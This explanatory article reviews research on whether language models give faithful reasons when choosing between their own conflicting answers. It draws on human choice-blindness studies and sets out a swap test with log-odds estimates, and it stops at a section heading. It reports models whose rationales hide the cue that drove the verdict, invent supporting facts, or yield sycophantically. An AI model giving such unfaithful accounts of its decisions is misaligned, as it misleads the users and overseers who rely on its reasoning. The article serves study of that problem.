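# Post hoc rationalization when language models judge between their own conflicting answers

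## What it means for a model to judge its own conflicting answers

Post hoc rationalization means constructing reasons to fit a decision that had other causes. Psychologists have long studied it in people. It has become a practical question about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers now routinely ask these models to assess their own text. The question is clearest when a model has given two incompatible answers and someone asks it which is right and why.

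In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three are wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Any two of these replies form a conflicting pair, meaning two answers by the same model to the same question that cannot both be right.

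Suppose someone pastes the first two dates into a new prompt and asks the model to choose one and explain why. Kalai and colleagues did not try this, but the model would likely pick one, say 15 June, and add that it agrees with published biographical information. The choice is the model's verdict, and the reasons it states, whether before or after the verdict, are its rationale. This rationale is very unlikely to be true, because a model with a usable record of the birthday would not have produced three different dates. The model may instead have chosen 15 June by chance or because of a cue, meaning a feature that should not affect the verdict. A cue could be a label calling one date newer, or the order of the dates in the prompt. A tendency to choose by place in the order is known as position bias.

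### How one model comes to give two answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far. The software around it then chooses one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The choice is usually partly random, so the same prompt can lead to 3 July on one run and 15 June on the next. Rationales vary in the same way, so one rationale from a single run is weak evidence for any conclusion. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that identical inputs can yield different explanations as well as different answers, and that deleting a comma can change the output.

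Kalai and colleagues show mathematically why birthdays are a bad case. They use the probabilities a model assigns to statements to classify them as true or false, and show that the model's error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice its error rate when classifying. This is only a lower bound, so a model may well generate mistakes that it could spot. But when facts follow no pattern, the generated errors come from the model's inability to tell true from false. So when a model gives conflicting answers to a question, it is often poorly placed to judge between them.

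Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested whether models find choosing easier than answering. They had each model write several answers to a question and scored one at random. Then they showed the model all of its answers and scored the one it picked. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-4-turbo's random answers were correct 79.9% of the time and its picks 80.1%. For the smallest Llama 2 base model, the figures were 37.1% and 20.2%. In 54 of 56 combinations of model and task, picking was not significantly better than taking an answer at random. Those models are far weaker than today's, and even among them the stronger ones chose somewhat better. Another result should hold up better as models improve. When the researchers replaced the wrong candidates on TriviaQA with answers to unrelated questions, the models chose much better. Their difficulty was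 in telling plausible answers apart, and a model's conflicting answers are usually all plausible.

Earlier turns of a conversation reach the model only as text in its context, the stretch of text it takes as input. If a user asks "why did you say 15 June?", the model works from the transcript and has no separate record of the calculation. An experimenter can therefore write the transcript and put words in the model's earlier turn that it never produced. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, place a piece of text in the model's own earlier turn and ask for a rating. They also ask for a rating of the same text in a fresh context, a new conversation in which the model sees the answers but not the exchange that produced them. Since the text is the same, any systematic difference between the ratings comes from the framing.

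### Three claims inside one suspicion

Saying that a model "made up its reasons" combines three claims: a cue influenced the verdict, the rationale does not mention the cue, and the model would have written a similar rationale for the opposite verdict. Any of these can be true without the others, so each needs its own test.

An experimenter can test whether a cue affects a judge's verdict from its choices alone, by keeping the answers fixed, changing the cue and counting how often the verdict changes. Let *X* be the texts under judgment, *C* the cue, *r* the verdict and *e* the explanation. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) call a judge cue-invariant if Pr(*r* | *X*, *C*) = Pr(*r* | *X*) and if, on average, measurable properties of *e* also stay the same when *C* changes. The two conditions can fail separately, so they measure how far the explanation drifts towards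 a false label in cases where the label leaves the verdict unchanged.

The most relevant figures on whether a rationale mentions the earlier answer come from *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). It tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence telling the model that it had selected a particular option for this exact question in a previous conversation. The option was always wrong. In 650 cases the model switched to it, but the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, acknowledged the planted sentence in only 35.5% of those cases. This was the lowest rate among the five kinds of worded hint compared; the rate for a hint that the answer came from unauthorized access to the answer key was 79.4%. The exact figure of 35.5% is not very reliable, because it rests on one model's grading and a second grading procedure put acknowledgment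 of the same hint at 68.6%. Across all hints, a rough keyword count found acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the final answer is much less likely to learn that the model considered the hint.

A model that doesn't mention a cue may still have relied on the reasons it gave. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might send the model back to an argument that then determines its verdict.

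The same paper contains a good example of a model changing its reasons to fit its answer. The question is whether a coin can be transported along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, the model writes that mercury's high viscosity would hold the coin back, and answers no. With a hint attributed to a professor, it writes that mercury's very low viscosity would let the coin move with the flow, and answers yes. Neither rationale mentions that most coins are less dense than mercury and float on it. Someone who saw only one of these rationales would have no reason to suspect that the model could also produce the other.

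In the birthday case, one claim can easily be true without the other. A model could write that it chose 15 June because the prompt labelled that date as the newer one. The rationale would then be an accurate account of how the cue changed the verdict. On another question, a model might choose correctly from solid knowledge but give a nearly empty rationale, saying only that its choice is "well documented", which it could equally have said of the other answer.

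A faithful rationale states what produced the verdict, while a post hoc rationalization is built to fit a verdict that something else produced. Readers cannot tell the two apart by how convincing the text is. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale justifies crediting a model with generating rationales, but not with identifying the source of its decision.

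### Verdict first or reasoning first

A prompt can ask for the verdict and the explanation in either order. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses both. In its predict-then-explain version, the model must reply with only one of the given choices and is then asked to explain it. In the other version, the explanation comes before the answer. Each token depends on the text before it, so if a model has already written "15 June", that answer can influence the explanation, but the explanation cannot have influenced the answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses "post-hoc explanation" in this sense of timing, for a justification that does not change the answer.

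A rationale can be true even if the model produces it after reaching a verdict. For example, a model might reject 1086 as the date of the Battle of Hastings because its training text overwhelmingly pairs the battle with 1066, and then explain that the battle took place in 1066. This explanation gives the real reason for the verdict, because the same association produced both.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that models' explanations of their own answers often carry real information. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. The study tested 18 models, randomly varying whether the answer or the explanation came first, and had other models make these predictions with and without the explanation. Explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. They also beat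 explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer, by a small but consistent margin of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the model family. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong conclusion. In one such case, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, on the stated principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were exchanged.

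Models can score better when they give a verdict before the critique. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether answers to medical and scientific questions met set criteria, with the critique either before or after the verdict. When the verdict came first, a separate model rated the critique and verdict as more consistent with each other in seven of eight settings, and accuracy was highest in five of the eight. The researchers suggest that a mistaken critique can lead a weaker judge to a wrong verdict. But rationalization would also make the critique agree with the verdict, so a high consistency score is not evidence that the critique is faithful.

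Judges sometimes open with the letter of one answer and then reason their way to the other. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found this on up to 5.5% of pairs, depending on the judge. Anyone who records only the opening letter as the verdict will misclassify those cases.

Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict sometimes helps. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges with and without this step. On the easier test set, judges generally did worse without it. On the harder set, weaker judges often did much worse without it, while a few of the strongest did about as well or slightly better.

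A model may reach its verdict before it starts reasoning. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, after each sentence of its reasoning and made it answer immediately. The answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, and after the last change the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. How much is settled in advance depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. On questions that mostly call for recall, the probes could often predict the answer near the start of the reasoning, well before a reader of the text could. On difficult science questions, the answer emerged much more gradually, as the written reasoning progressed.

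A model's early answer can still change. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on four yes-or-no tasks. For 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task, deleting the reasoning changed the answer in at most a fifth of cases. Replacing it with misleading reasoning had a larger effect, and on one task, spotting anachronisms, it changed more than half of every model's answers. The team also pushed the models' internal activity towards the wrong answer. Some models then invented facts to support that answer, in one case that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, similarly altered a model's decisions about whether to call a software tool, and report that the reasoning often rationalized the altered decision instead of resisting it. Such experiments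 are unusually clean because the experimenters know that their own intervention caused the decision.

Fixing an answer in advance is different from giving an unfaithful account of it, and the two may even tend to occur on different questions. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers stay the same with or without reasoning mostly where the model's belief is strong, whereas unfaithful reasoning is more likely where its belief is weak. If this carries over to judging, unfaithful reasoning should be more likely when a model judges its own conflicting answers, since a model that contradicts itself presumably has no firm belief.

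### Lying, error and sycophancy

Lying means saying something one believes is false in order to mislead. Rationalization requires no such intent, and a test that catches a false rationale does not show whether it was a lie or a rationalization. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) had models review their own faulty reasoning in a separate chat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged an illogical step in all 13 cases that humans had confirmed as faulty, and the paper treats this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of such errors. This is weak evidence, because the model also raised 40 false alarms in the same set of 69 questions, and finding a fault on review does not show that the model noticed it while writing.

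Plain error is also different from rationalization. If a model has learned a wrong birthday from its training text, chooses that date and says it remembers it, the verdict is false but the rationale may be faithful. Guessing is also a form of error, and Kalai and colleagues argue that training encourages it because most tests give full marks for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know". A guess becomes a rationalization only when the model justifies it with reasons that played no part in the choice.

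Sycophancy means giving way to a user. The term describes why the model reached its verdict, while rationalization describes the account it gives afterwards, so one reply can show both. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, treats two patterns as signs of sycophancy in its grading instructions but labels only the second post hoc rationalization. In the first, the model reasons correctly and then switches to the user's wrong answer without citing new evidence. In the second, it acknowledges the correct answer and then reinterprets the picture to suit the user. In the birthday case, a user who remarks "I think it's June" gives the model an opinion to defer to, so a careful experiment leaves such remarks out.

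### Where models judge their own work

Coding agents review their own changes to a program, sometimes as the last check before the change goes in, and this setting worries Khullar and colleagues most. Other systems generate many answers to one request and have a judge select the best. This is called best-of-*N*, and Zhang and colleagues include it in their tests. Models also judge their own answers during training. In the self-rewarding method that Jiang and colleagues discuss, a model scores its answers and then learns from the resulting preferences, so a cue that sways the scores can become part of what the model learns.

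Self-critique, in which a model looks for faults in its own output, appears in all of these settings, but most of the evidence about judging concerns texts in general. Tapwal and colleagues had judges compare summaries written by other systems. Young told models about an earlier answer they had never given and showed them no second answer. Khullar and colleagues used the models' own output but asked them to rate one action at a time. Jiang and colleagues come nearest to the birthday case, because their model chose among several of its own answers. However, those answers did not have to conflict, and the study scored only whether the choice was correct, not the stated reasons. How far each result applies to a model judging its own conflicting answers depends on which features of that case the experiment included: answers the model wrote itself, a contradiction between them, a forced choice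 and a recorded rationale.

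## Choice blindness and confabulation in people

Psychologists cannot directly observe why a person made a choice. To test the person's explanation, they usually control what causes the choice, or what appears to result from it, and then ask for the reason. A false explanation given without intent to deceive is called a confabulation.

Split-brain patients provide especially clear examples. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat severe epilepsy. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described one such case in 1978. Experimenters showed a snow scene to the right half of a patient's brain and a chicken claw to the left half, which controls speech. The patient's left hand, which the right half controls, pointed to a picture of a shovel. When they asked him why, he replied that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The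 left half of his brain, which produced this answer, had no information about the snow. The experimenters knew that the answer was wrong because they had supplied the cause themselves, as in the experiments that alter a model's internal activity.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that healthy people also misreport the causes of their choices. In their best-known demonstration, presented as a consumer survey, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality and why. Nisbett and Wilson wrote that people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. The percentages they published a year later were 12, 17, 31 and 40 from left to right, a ratio of about 3.3 to one (reproduced in Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item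 from Identical Objects*). Nobody named position as a reason, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. Most of the cues they expected to influence people in their experiments had no effect, while many they expected to be ineffective worked. An experimenter therefore has to measure a cue's effect before asking whether people acknowledge it.

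When people admit that something influenced them, that is also weak evidence that it did. In another experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. The pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide", but when asked directly about the word pairs, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the number actually influenced, which they estimated by comparison with students who had not seen the pairs. Across eight target words, this ratio ranged from 0 to 244%. A ratio above 100% means that more students reported an influence than were influenced, so some of the reports must have been wrong.

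Position itself probably did not influence choices in the stocking experiment. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, note that people inspected the pairs one at a time from left to right. They may have followed a simple rule of preferring the current pair if it was no worse than the one before. With identical pairs, this rule always leads to the last one. If so, position mattered only because it set the order of inspection, and people who said they had judged by quality were right. Newell and Shanks compare them to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. Nobody would say that the day of the week influenced that person's choice.

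The rule cannot be the whole explanation, because only 40% of people chose the last pair. It also doesn't fully justify the reasons they gave, since someone who praised the quality of the last pair named a property that all four shared, and under this rule the order broke the tie. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends the participants differently, arguing that the experiment tests whether people know what caused their decision process, not whether they can observe the process itself. If so, people may still be able to introspect, but an overseer who reads a rationale usually wants to know what caused the decision.

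Later studies of position have produced mixed results. Nakajima and colleagues cite one that found the preference for the right only under time pressure, and an American supermarket study in which shoppers favoured the middle. In an earlier experiment by Nakajima, people wore a blood-pressure cuff on one arm, which led them to pick goods from a shelf with the other hand. Those using the right hand took 62% of their items from the rightmost row, and those using the left took 63% from the leftmost. The stocking experiment cannot separate the effect of position from that of inspection order, because the rightmost pair was also the last. Prompts have the same problem, since the second answer always comes later in the text.

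Nisbett and Wilson also claimed that people explain their own behaviour no better than an outside observer could. Newell and Shanks reject this, citing later research in which people's own reports predicted their behaviour better than observers did. Similarly, Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of their own answers had a small advantage over another model's explanations.

### Choosing one face and defending another

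The stocking experiment shows the effect of position only across a group. A quarter of people would have chosen the rightmost pair by chance, so nobody can tell which of the 40% who chose it were influenced by its position. A research group at Lund University in Sweden found a way to detect false accounts from individuals. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents this method as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work.

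Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Failing to notice such a swap is called choice blindness.

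Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including those they reported afterwards, they detected no more than 26%. They noticed swaps between very different faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. Unlimited time to choose helped somewhat, but participants still noticed no more than 27% of swaps on the spot, even when the faces were dissimilar.

The number of later detections depended heavily on the questions. The experimenters began by asking whether anything had seemed odd, then asked more specific questions, and finally revealed the trick and let people pick out the suspect photographs. If they had stopped after the opening question, they would have recorded only one later detection. They also described the trick as a hypothetical experiment to people who had not noticed it, and 84% of them said they would have noticed it.

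People explained swapped choices much as they explained real ones. The explanations were similar in length, and raters who did not know which were which found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Some explanations were demonstrably false because they cited a feature that only the substituted face had. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair. A few explanations were clearly based on the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the substituted photograph looked solemn. Others, such as "she has a nice face", would have fitted either photograph.

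People's explanations of choices they did not make resemble their explanations of real choices, so confidence and detail are poor guides to which reasons are true. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading, on which the explanations of real choices are suspect too. The similarity alone does not establish this, since a person can give true and false reasons in the same tone.

### Effects on later choices

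A swap can also change what people choose next. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the procedure with 40 people, then showed them the same pairs again without swaps. People chose the same face again 93.3% of the time after an ordinary trial, but returned to their original choice only 56.6% of the time after a swap, and 43.8% after an unnoticed swap. When they rated each face separately at the end, they also gave higher ratings to rejected faces that a swap had presented as chosen.

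The swap gave people longer to look at the rejected face, which might have made it more attractive to them. To test this, the researchers openly handed another group the rejected face and had them look at it for ten seconds. This group kept its original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with about 62% after a swap. The difference is only just statistically significant, but it suggests that longer viewing does not fully explain why people changed their choices after a swap.

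This resembles choice-supportive bias, in which people become more confident in an option because they have chosen it, except that these participants only believed they had chosen it. The researchers favour self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their preferences partly from what they believe they have done. A model that infers its earlier view from a transcript does something similar. The experiment does not show how much of the effect came from believing they had made the choice and how much from explaining it, because participants did both.

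### Morals, votes and pensions

The Lund group also tested opinions that matter more to most people than which of two strangers is prettier. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a paper survey that secretly reversed some statements after people had answered. For example, someone who had agreed that it is morally reprehensible to risk harming the innocent would see a survey showing that they had agreed it is permissible. Corbyn's *People Can Be Tricked into Reversing Their Opinions on Morality* reports that 160 volunteers responded to 12 statements, and that some constructed good arguments against their original positions. The detection rate was about 50%, much higher than for faces. The group also reports that a similar trick strongly influenced voting intentions a week before a national election.

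People invented reasons less often in an experiment on pensions. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, had 98 people build hypothetical pension portfolios of three to six funds. In two of the five rounds, the experimenters replaced one fund before showing the portfolio back for comment. Participants noticed 24.5% of the replacements with a similar fund and at least 33.8% of those with a much riskier or safer one. The experiment stopped at the first detection, so the second figure would be 50% if everyone who noticed a similar fund would also have noticed a much riskier or safer one. Among the comments of people who missed a replacement, only 20% implied a significant change of preference and 62% were consistent with the original preferences. People can therefore miss a swap without making up reasons for it, so an experiment should count the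 two separately.

### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

In these experiments, people defended choices they had not made. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016), people unknowingly evaluated their own arguments, which is the nearest human counterpart to a model judging its own conflicting answers.

In the first experiment, 237 people solved five logic problems, picking one of five options each time and writing an argument for it. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer alongside another participant's answer and argument, and could change their minds. On one problem, the reminder showed an answer they had not given, and their real answer and argument were presented as the other participant's. The false answer was a common mistake for people who had answered correctly, and the correct answer for people who had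 not.

When the researchers revealed the trick, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. Of the rest, 56% had rejected their own argument and kept the answer attributed to them. They were more likely to do so if their argument supported a wrong answer (66%) than a right one (41%). In a second experiment with 174 people, 58% of those who hadn't noticed the trick rejected their own argument, again more often if it supported a wrong answer (69%) than a right one (43%).

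The second experiment also tested whether writing an argument helps people find their own mistakes. Participants gave a quick answer, then had to justify it and could revise it. They changed 17% of wrong answers and 13% of right ones, so justifying an answer barely helped them tell whether it was right. Judging the same arguments when they were presented as a stranger's helped considerably, but roughly two in five people who had been right switched to a wrong answer.

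Participants in this design believed both that someone else had written their argument and that they themselves had given the opposite answer. Rejecting the argument therefore meant keeping the answer they thought was theirs, and loyalty to that answer could explain much of the 56%. But they rejected arguments for wrong answers more often, which loyalty alone would not explain, so the content must have mattered too. An experimenter working with a model can separate the effects of the two beliefs by separately varying who wrote the argument and which answer the model supposedly gave.

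The analysis also leaves out everyone who said they had noticed, and these people had solved the problem correctly more often. According to Discover magazine, some of the remaining participants may not have been paying attention.

### Do people really miss the swap?

Participants in a choice blindness experiment may notice the swap but say nothing, out of politeness or reluctance to accuse the experimenter of a trick. Their explanations would then be pretense rather than confabulation. Johansson and colleagues reply that people who reported noticing a swap later returned to their original choice 82.5% of the time, compared with 43.8% when they did not report it. This supports their view, but people with firmer preferences may be more likely both to notice a swap and to repeat their choice. Vogel addressed the objection more directly in a thesis, finding that people missed some false feedback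 even when instructed to detect it.

People may also register a swap without reporting it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, in two experiments. They widened on swapped trials whether or not the person reported anything, and the paper calls this conclusive evidence of covert detection. That seems too strong, because Johansson and colleagues had cited eye-tracking data in which pupils widened only when people reported the swap, and the newer experiments had few participants for some comparisons. A wider pupil also does not prove that someone was conscious of the swap. Still, the result makes it harder to assume that people who don't report a swap failed to notice it.

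The same paper raises the possibility that people change their minds or do not care which picture they receive. In that case, their reasons might truthfully describe why they like the picture they received, though not why they chose the other one.

Better questioning can bring out memories that people do not use spontaneously. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, repeated the face experiment but added a guided interview on one of the three swapped trials. The interviewer handed the photograph back face down and helped the participant relive what they had seen, heard and felt while choosing. Participants detected 80% of swaps with this help, while the trials without it gave results similar to those of the original experiment. The study did not test the interview and the hidden photograph separately, however, so part of the improvement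 may come from recalling the choice before seeing the wrong face.

Rationalization may also be useful. The psychologist Fiery Cushman argued in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that instincts, habits and social norms often lead people to sensible actions without reasoning. By working out which beliefs and desires would have justified an action, and then adopting them, a person can use some of that wisdom in later decisions, even though those beliefs and desires did not cause the original action. This defence applies only if the original action had some merit. If the order of two answers decided a verdict, rationalizing it would produce little of use for later decisions.

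### What carries over to models

Much of the procedure, including the scoring, can be applied to language models. An experimenter can vary a cue, as in the stocking experiment, or tell a model that it chose the answer it rejected, as Wu did in a 2026 study of human annotators and models. To adapt Trouche's design, the experimenter can compare how a model judges answers presented as its own and as someone else's. A rationale can be shown to be false about the original choice only if it depends on something specific to the substituted answer, so praise that would fit either answer is inconclusive.

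Some parts of these experiments are easier with models than with people. Once a person has caught one swap, they watch for others, so Johansson and colleagues also had to calculate detection rates without the trials that followed a detection. An experimenter can restart a model from the same text as often as necessary, with and without the swap. Separate runs can also test whether the model objects to the swap unprompted and whether it objects when asked, without one question hinting at the next.

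Sycophancy in models is a counterpart to politeness in people, because a model may go along with a user's false claim about what it chose. It would be useful to add a condition that tells the model to look for errors, as Vogel told people to. Models have no obvious counterpart to bodily signals. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they wanted when they had reached it through the wrong action, so people seem to rely partly on a sense of their own movements when they check outcomes.

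The largest difference between people and models is memory. A participant holding the wrong photograph must remember the right one to notice the swap, and Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom found that people later often remembered the swapped choice as their own. A model can often reread its choice. If its original verdict is still in the context and it defends the opposite one without mentioning the change, forgetting does not explain this. If the experimenter has overwritten the verdict or started a fresh context, the model has no record against which to check a claim about what it chose. Accepting the claim then shows that the model relies on its transcript, which is different from choice blindness.

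## Testing whether order or recency decides the verdict

Nisbett and Wilson could not tell which of their stocking choosers had been influenced by position. With a model, an experimenter can exchange the two answers and ask again. Researchers routinely run this swap test on models that act as judges. For the two birthdays from the opening example, it works as follows:

1. Write a prompt containing the question, both answers and an instruction to choose one. Leave out dates of writing, authorship and any opinion from the user.
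2. Run it with 15 June in the first slot and 3 July in the second, and record which date the model chooses.
3. Open a fresh context, exchange the two answers, change nothing else and run it again.
4. Compare the two verdicts. If the model chose the same date twice, the verdict followed the content. If it chose different dates, it chose either the first slot both times or the last slot both times.

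Experimenters should record the date of the chosen answer, not its letter. A model that replies "A" both times looks consistent, but A stood for a different answer each time.

Some prompts also allow a tie, which makes the count harder to interpret. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) treat a tie in one order and a win for the first answer in the other as a preference for the first slot. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes a model, Mistral-Small-24B, that sometimes picked a winner when the favoured answer stood first and declined to pick one when it stood second. It never picked different winners in the two orders, so a count of reversed winners would have missed the effect. As *mimeo* (2026) points out, when ties are allowed, the rate at which two verdicts agree by chance depends on how often the judge calls wins, losses and ties, so 50% is no longer the right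 comparison.

When one answer is known to be correct, a common rule counts the judge as right only if it chooses that answer in both orders. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) calls this consistent accuracy. A judge that always chooses the answer shown first scores zero under this rule, although its ordinary accuracy over both orders is 50%. A judge that chooses at random scores 25%.

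### Separating the slot from the content

A simple model turns the two results into separate estimates for content and slot. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Let *d* be the pull of the content towards 15 June and *b* the advantage of standing first. Then the log-odds of choosing 15 June are:

- *d* + *b* when 15 June stands first
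- *d* − *b* when 15 June stands second

Half the sum of the two log-odds is therefore *d*, and half the difference is *b*. A negative *b* means the last slot has the advantage.

Suppose that over many runs the model chooses 15 June 80% of the time when that date is listed first and 40% when it is listed second. The log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, which give *b* = (1.39 + 0.41)/2 = 0.90 and *d* = (1.39 − 0.41)/2 = 0.49. Without any slot advantage, the model would choose 15 June about 62% of the time. The slot matters more than the content, since the model would choose the first of two equally attractive answers about 71% of the time.

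Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used the same subtraction to cancel the slot term. They had 12 models choose between investment portfolios by writing a single letter, and ran each pair in both orders. They also included a placebo in which both portfolios were identical, so only the slot or the letter could favour one of them. In the placebo, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, split its choices roughly 58 to 42 on average, while GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet put nearly all of theirs on one option. Replacing A and B with other labels made no meaningful difference, which suggests that the letters were not responsible.

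A placebo also helps test the simple model, which fits any single pair of answers. Two percentages always yield some *d* and *b*, even if the true slot advantage varies between pairs. If identical answers give a very different *b* from the swapped pair, the experimenter should not use one pair's estimate for other pairs.

### Near-ties

The slot matters most when the answers are close. With *b* at 0.90 and no difference in content, moving an answer from second to first raises its chance of winning from 29% to 71%. If the content strongly favours that answer, with *d* at 3, the same move raises its chance only from 89% to 98%. The move adds the same amount to the log-odds in both cases, but that amount changes the probability less when the probability is already close to 100%.

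*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* gave six models 4,200 pairs in both orders, along with control pairs that had a clear correct verdict. The models judged every control correctly in both orders. On pairs where equally many criteria favoured each answer, two models always declined to choose. The other four occasionally chose, each time picking the answer displayed first.

Shi and colleagues also found that the difference in quality between two answers strongly affects whether a verdict stays the same when their order is swapped. But this result is partly built into their measure, because they estimate the quality gap from the judge's own win rates and count an order-dependent verdict as half a win for each answer. If all of a judge's verdicts depended on order, the answers would therefore appear equal in quality. A cleaner test would measure quality independently of the judge, for instance by checking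 the answers against known correct ones.

A single swap says little about a near-tie, because the model's choices are partly random. If the model from the worked example ran once in each order, the possible results would be:

| Verdict with 15 June first | Verdict with 15 June second | What the verdicts seem to follow | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June | 15 June | Content | 32% |
| 3 July | 3 July | Content | 12% |
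| 15 June | 3 July | First slot | 48% |
| 3 July | 15 June | Last slot | 8% |

The same model could thus appear to follow the content, the first slot or the last slot. A model that chose at random, with no slot preference, would reverse its verdict half the time. So a reversal on one pair doesn't prove position bias, and order may still have influenced a verdict that stays the same.

The remedy is to run each order many times. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) runs each test of bias 50 times and reports that earlier work relied on a single trial. Even with 50 runs per order, the 95% margin of error in the worked example would be about 0.45 on both *b* and *d*. The slot effect would be clear, but the preference for 15 June could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate. With ten runs per order, the experimenter could not tell which date the model preferred.

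Setting the temperature to zero makes the software take the most probable token every time. This removes most of the randomness, but the verdicts would still show only which influence was larger, not the size of either. The model in the example would choose the first slot in both orders, because *b* is larger than *d*. If *d* were 1, it would choose 15 June in both orders, although the slot would still shift the probabilities. Where a model's developers expose its token probabilities, an experimenter can read the log-odds directly, as Buchanan and Foster did with open models.

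### Three kinds of recency

A model that seems to prefer the most recent answer may be responding to the answer's later position, to its having been generated later, or to a label marking it as newer. Shi and colleagues use "recency" only for position. The three usually coincide in ordinary conversation, so an experimenter has to separate them deliberately.

The experimenter varies only the slot by running the plain swap test without headings such as "first attempt" and "revised answer", which would indicate which answer was written first.

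If the experimenter samples the two answers in separate runs and pastes them into a fresh context, nothing in the prompt shows which was generated first, so the time of generation can affect the verdict only through the text itself. This can happen when both answers come from one conversation, because the model had the first answer in its context when it wrote the second and may have corrected a mistake. To check, the experimenter can show many such pairs without labels, each in a fresh context and in both orders, and count how often the later-written answer wins. If it still has an advantage after averaging over the two orders, that advantage comes from the content. The experimenter can also swap the answers in the transcript of the original conversation, but this changes which answer the model appears to have given last, so attachment to an earlier answer, the subject of the next section,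 could affect the result.

To vary a date label, the experimenter tells the model that one answer is newer and assigns that label at random, whatever the truth. Crossing the label with the slot gives four prompts. If *c* is the advantage of being called newer, the log-odds of choosing 15 June are:

| | 15 June labelled newer | 15 June labelled older |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June first | *d* + *b* + *c* | *d* + *b* − *c* |
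| 15 June second | *d* − *b* + *c* | *d* − *b* − *c* |

*c* is the sum of the two log-odds in the "newer" column minus the sum of the two in the "older" column, all divided by four. The question should have an answer that does not change, such as a person's date of birth. If the question asks for the name of a country's prime minister, a later date is a good reason to prefer an answer. The same design can also be used to record whether the model mentions the date in its rationale, which a later section discusses.

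Studies of position bias, including all those below, vary only the slot in which an answer appears and not the other two factors, so they do not show that models trust newer answers.

### How often a swap changes the verdict

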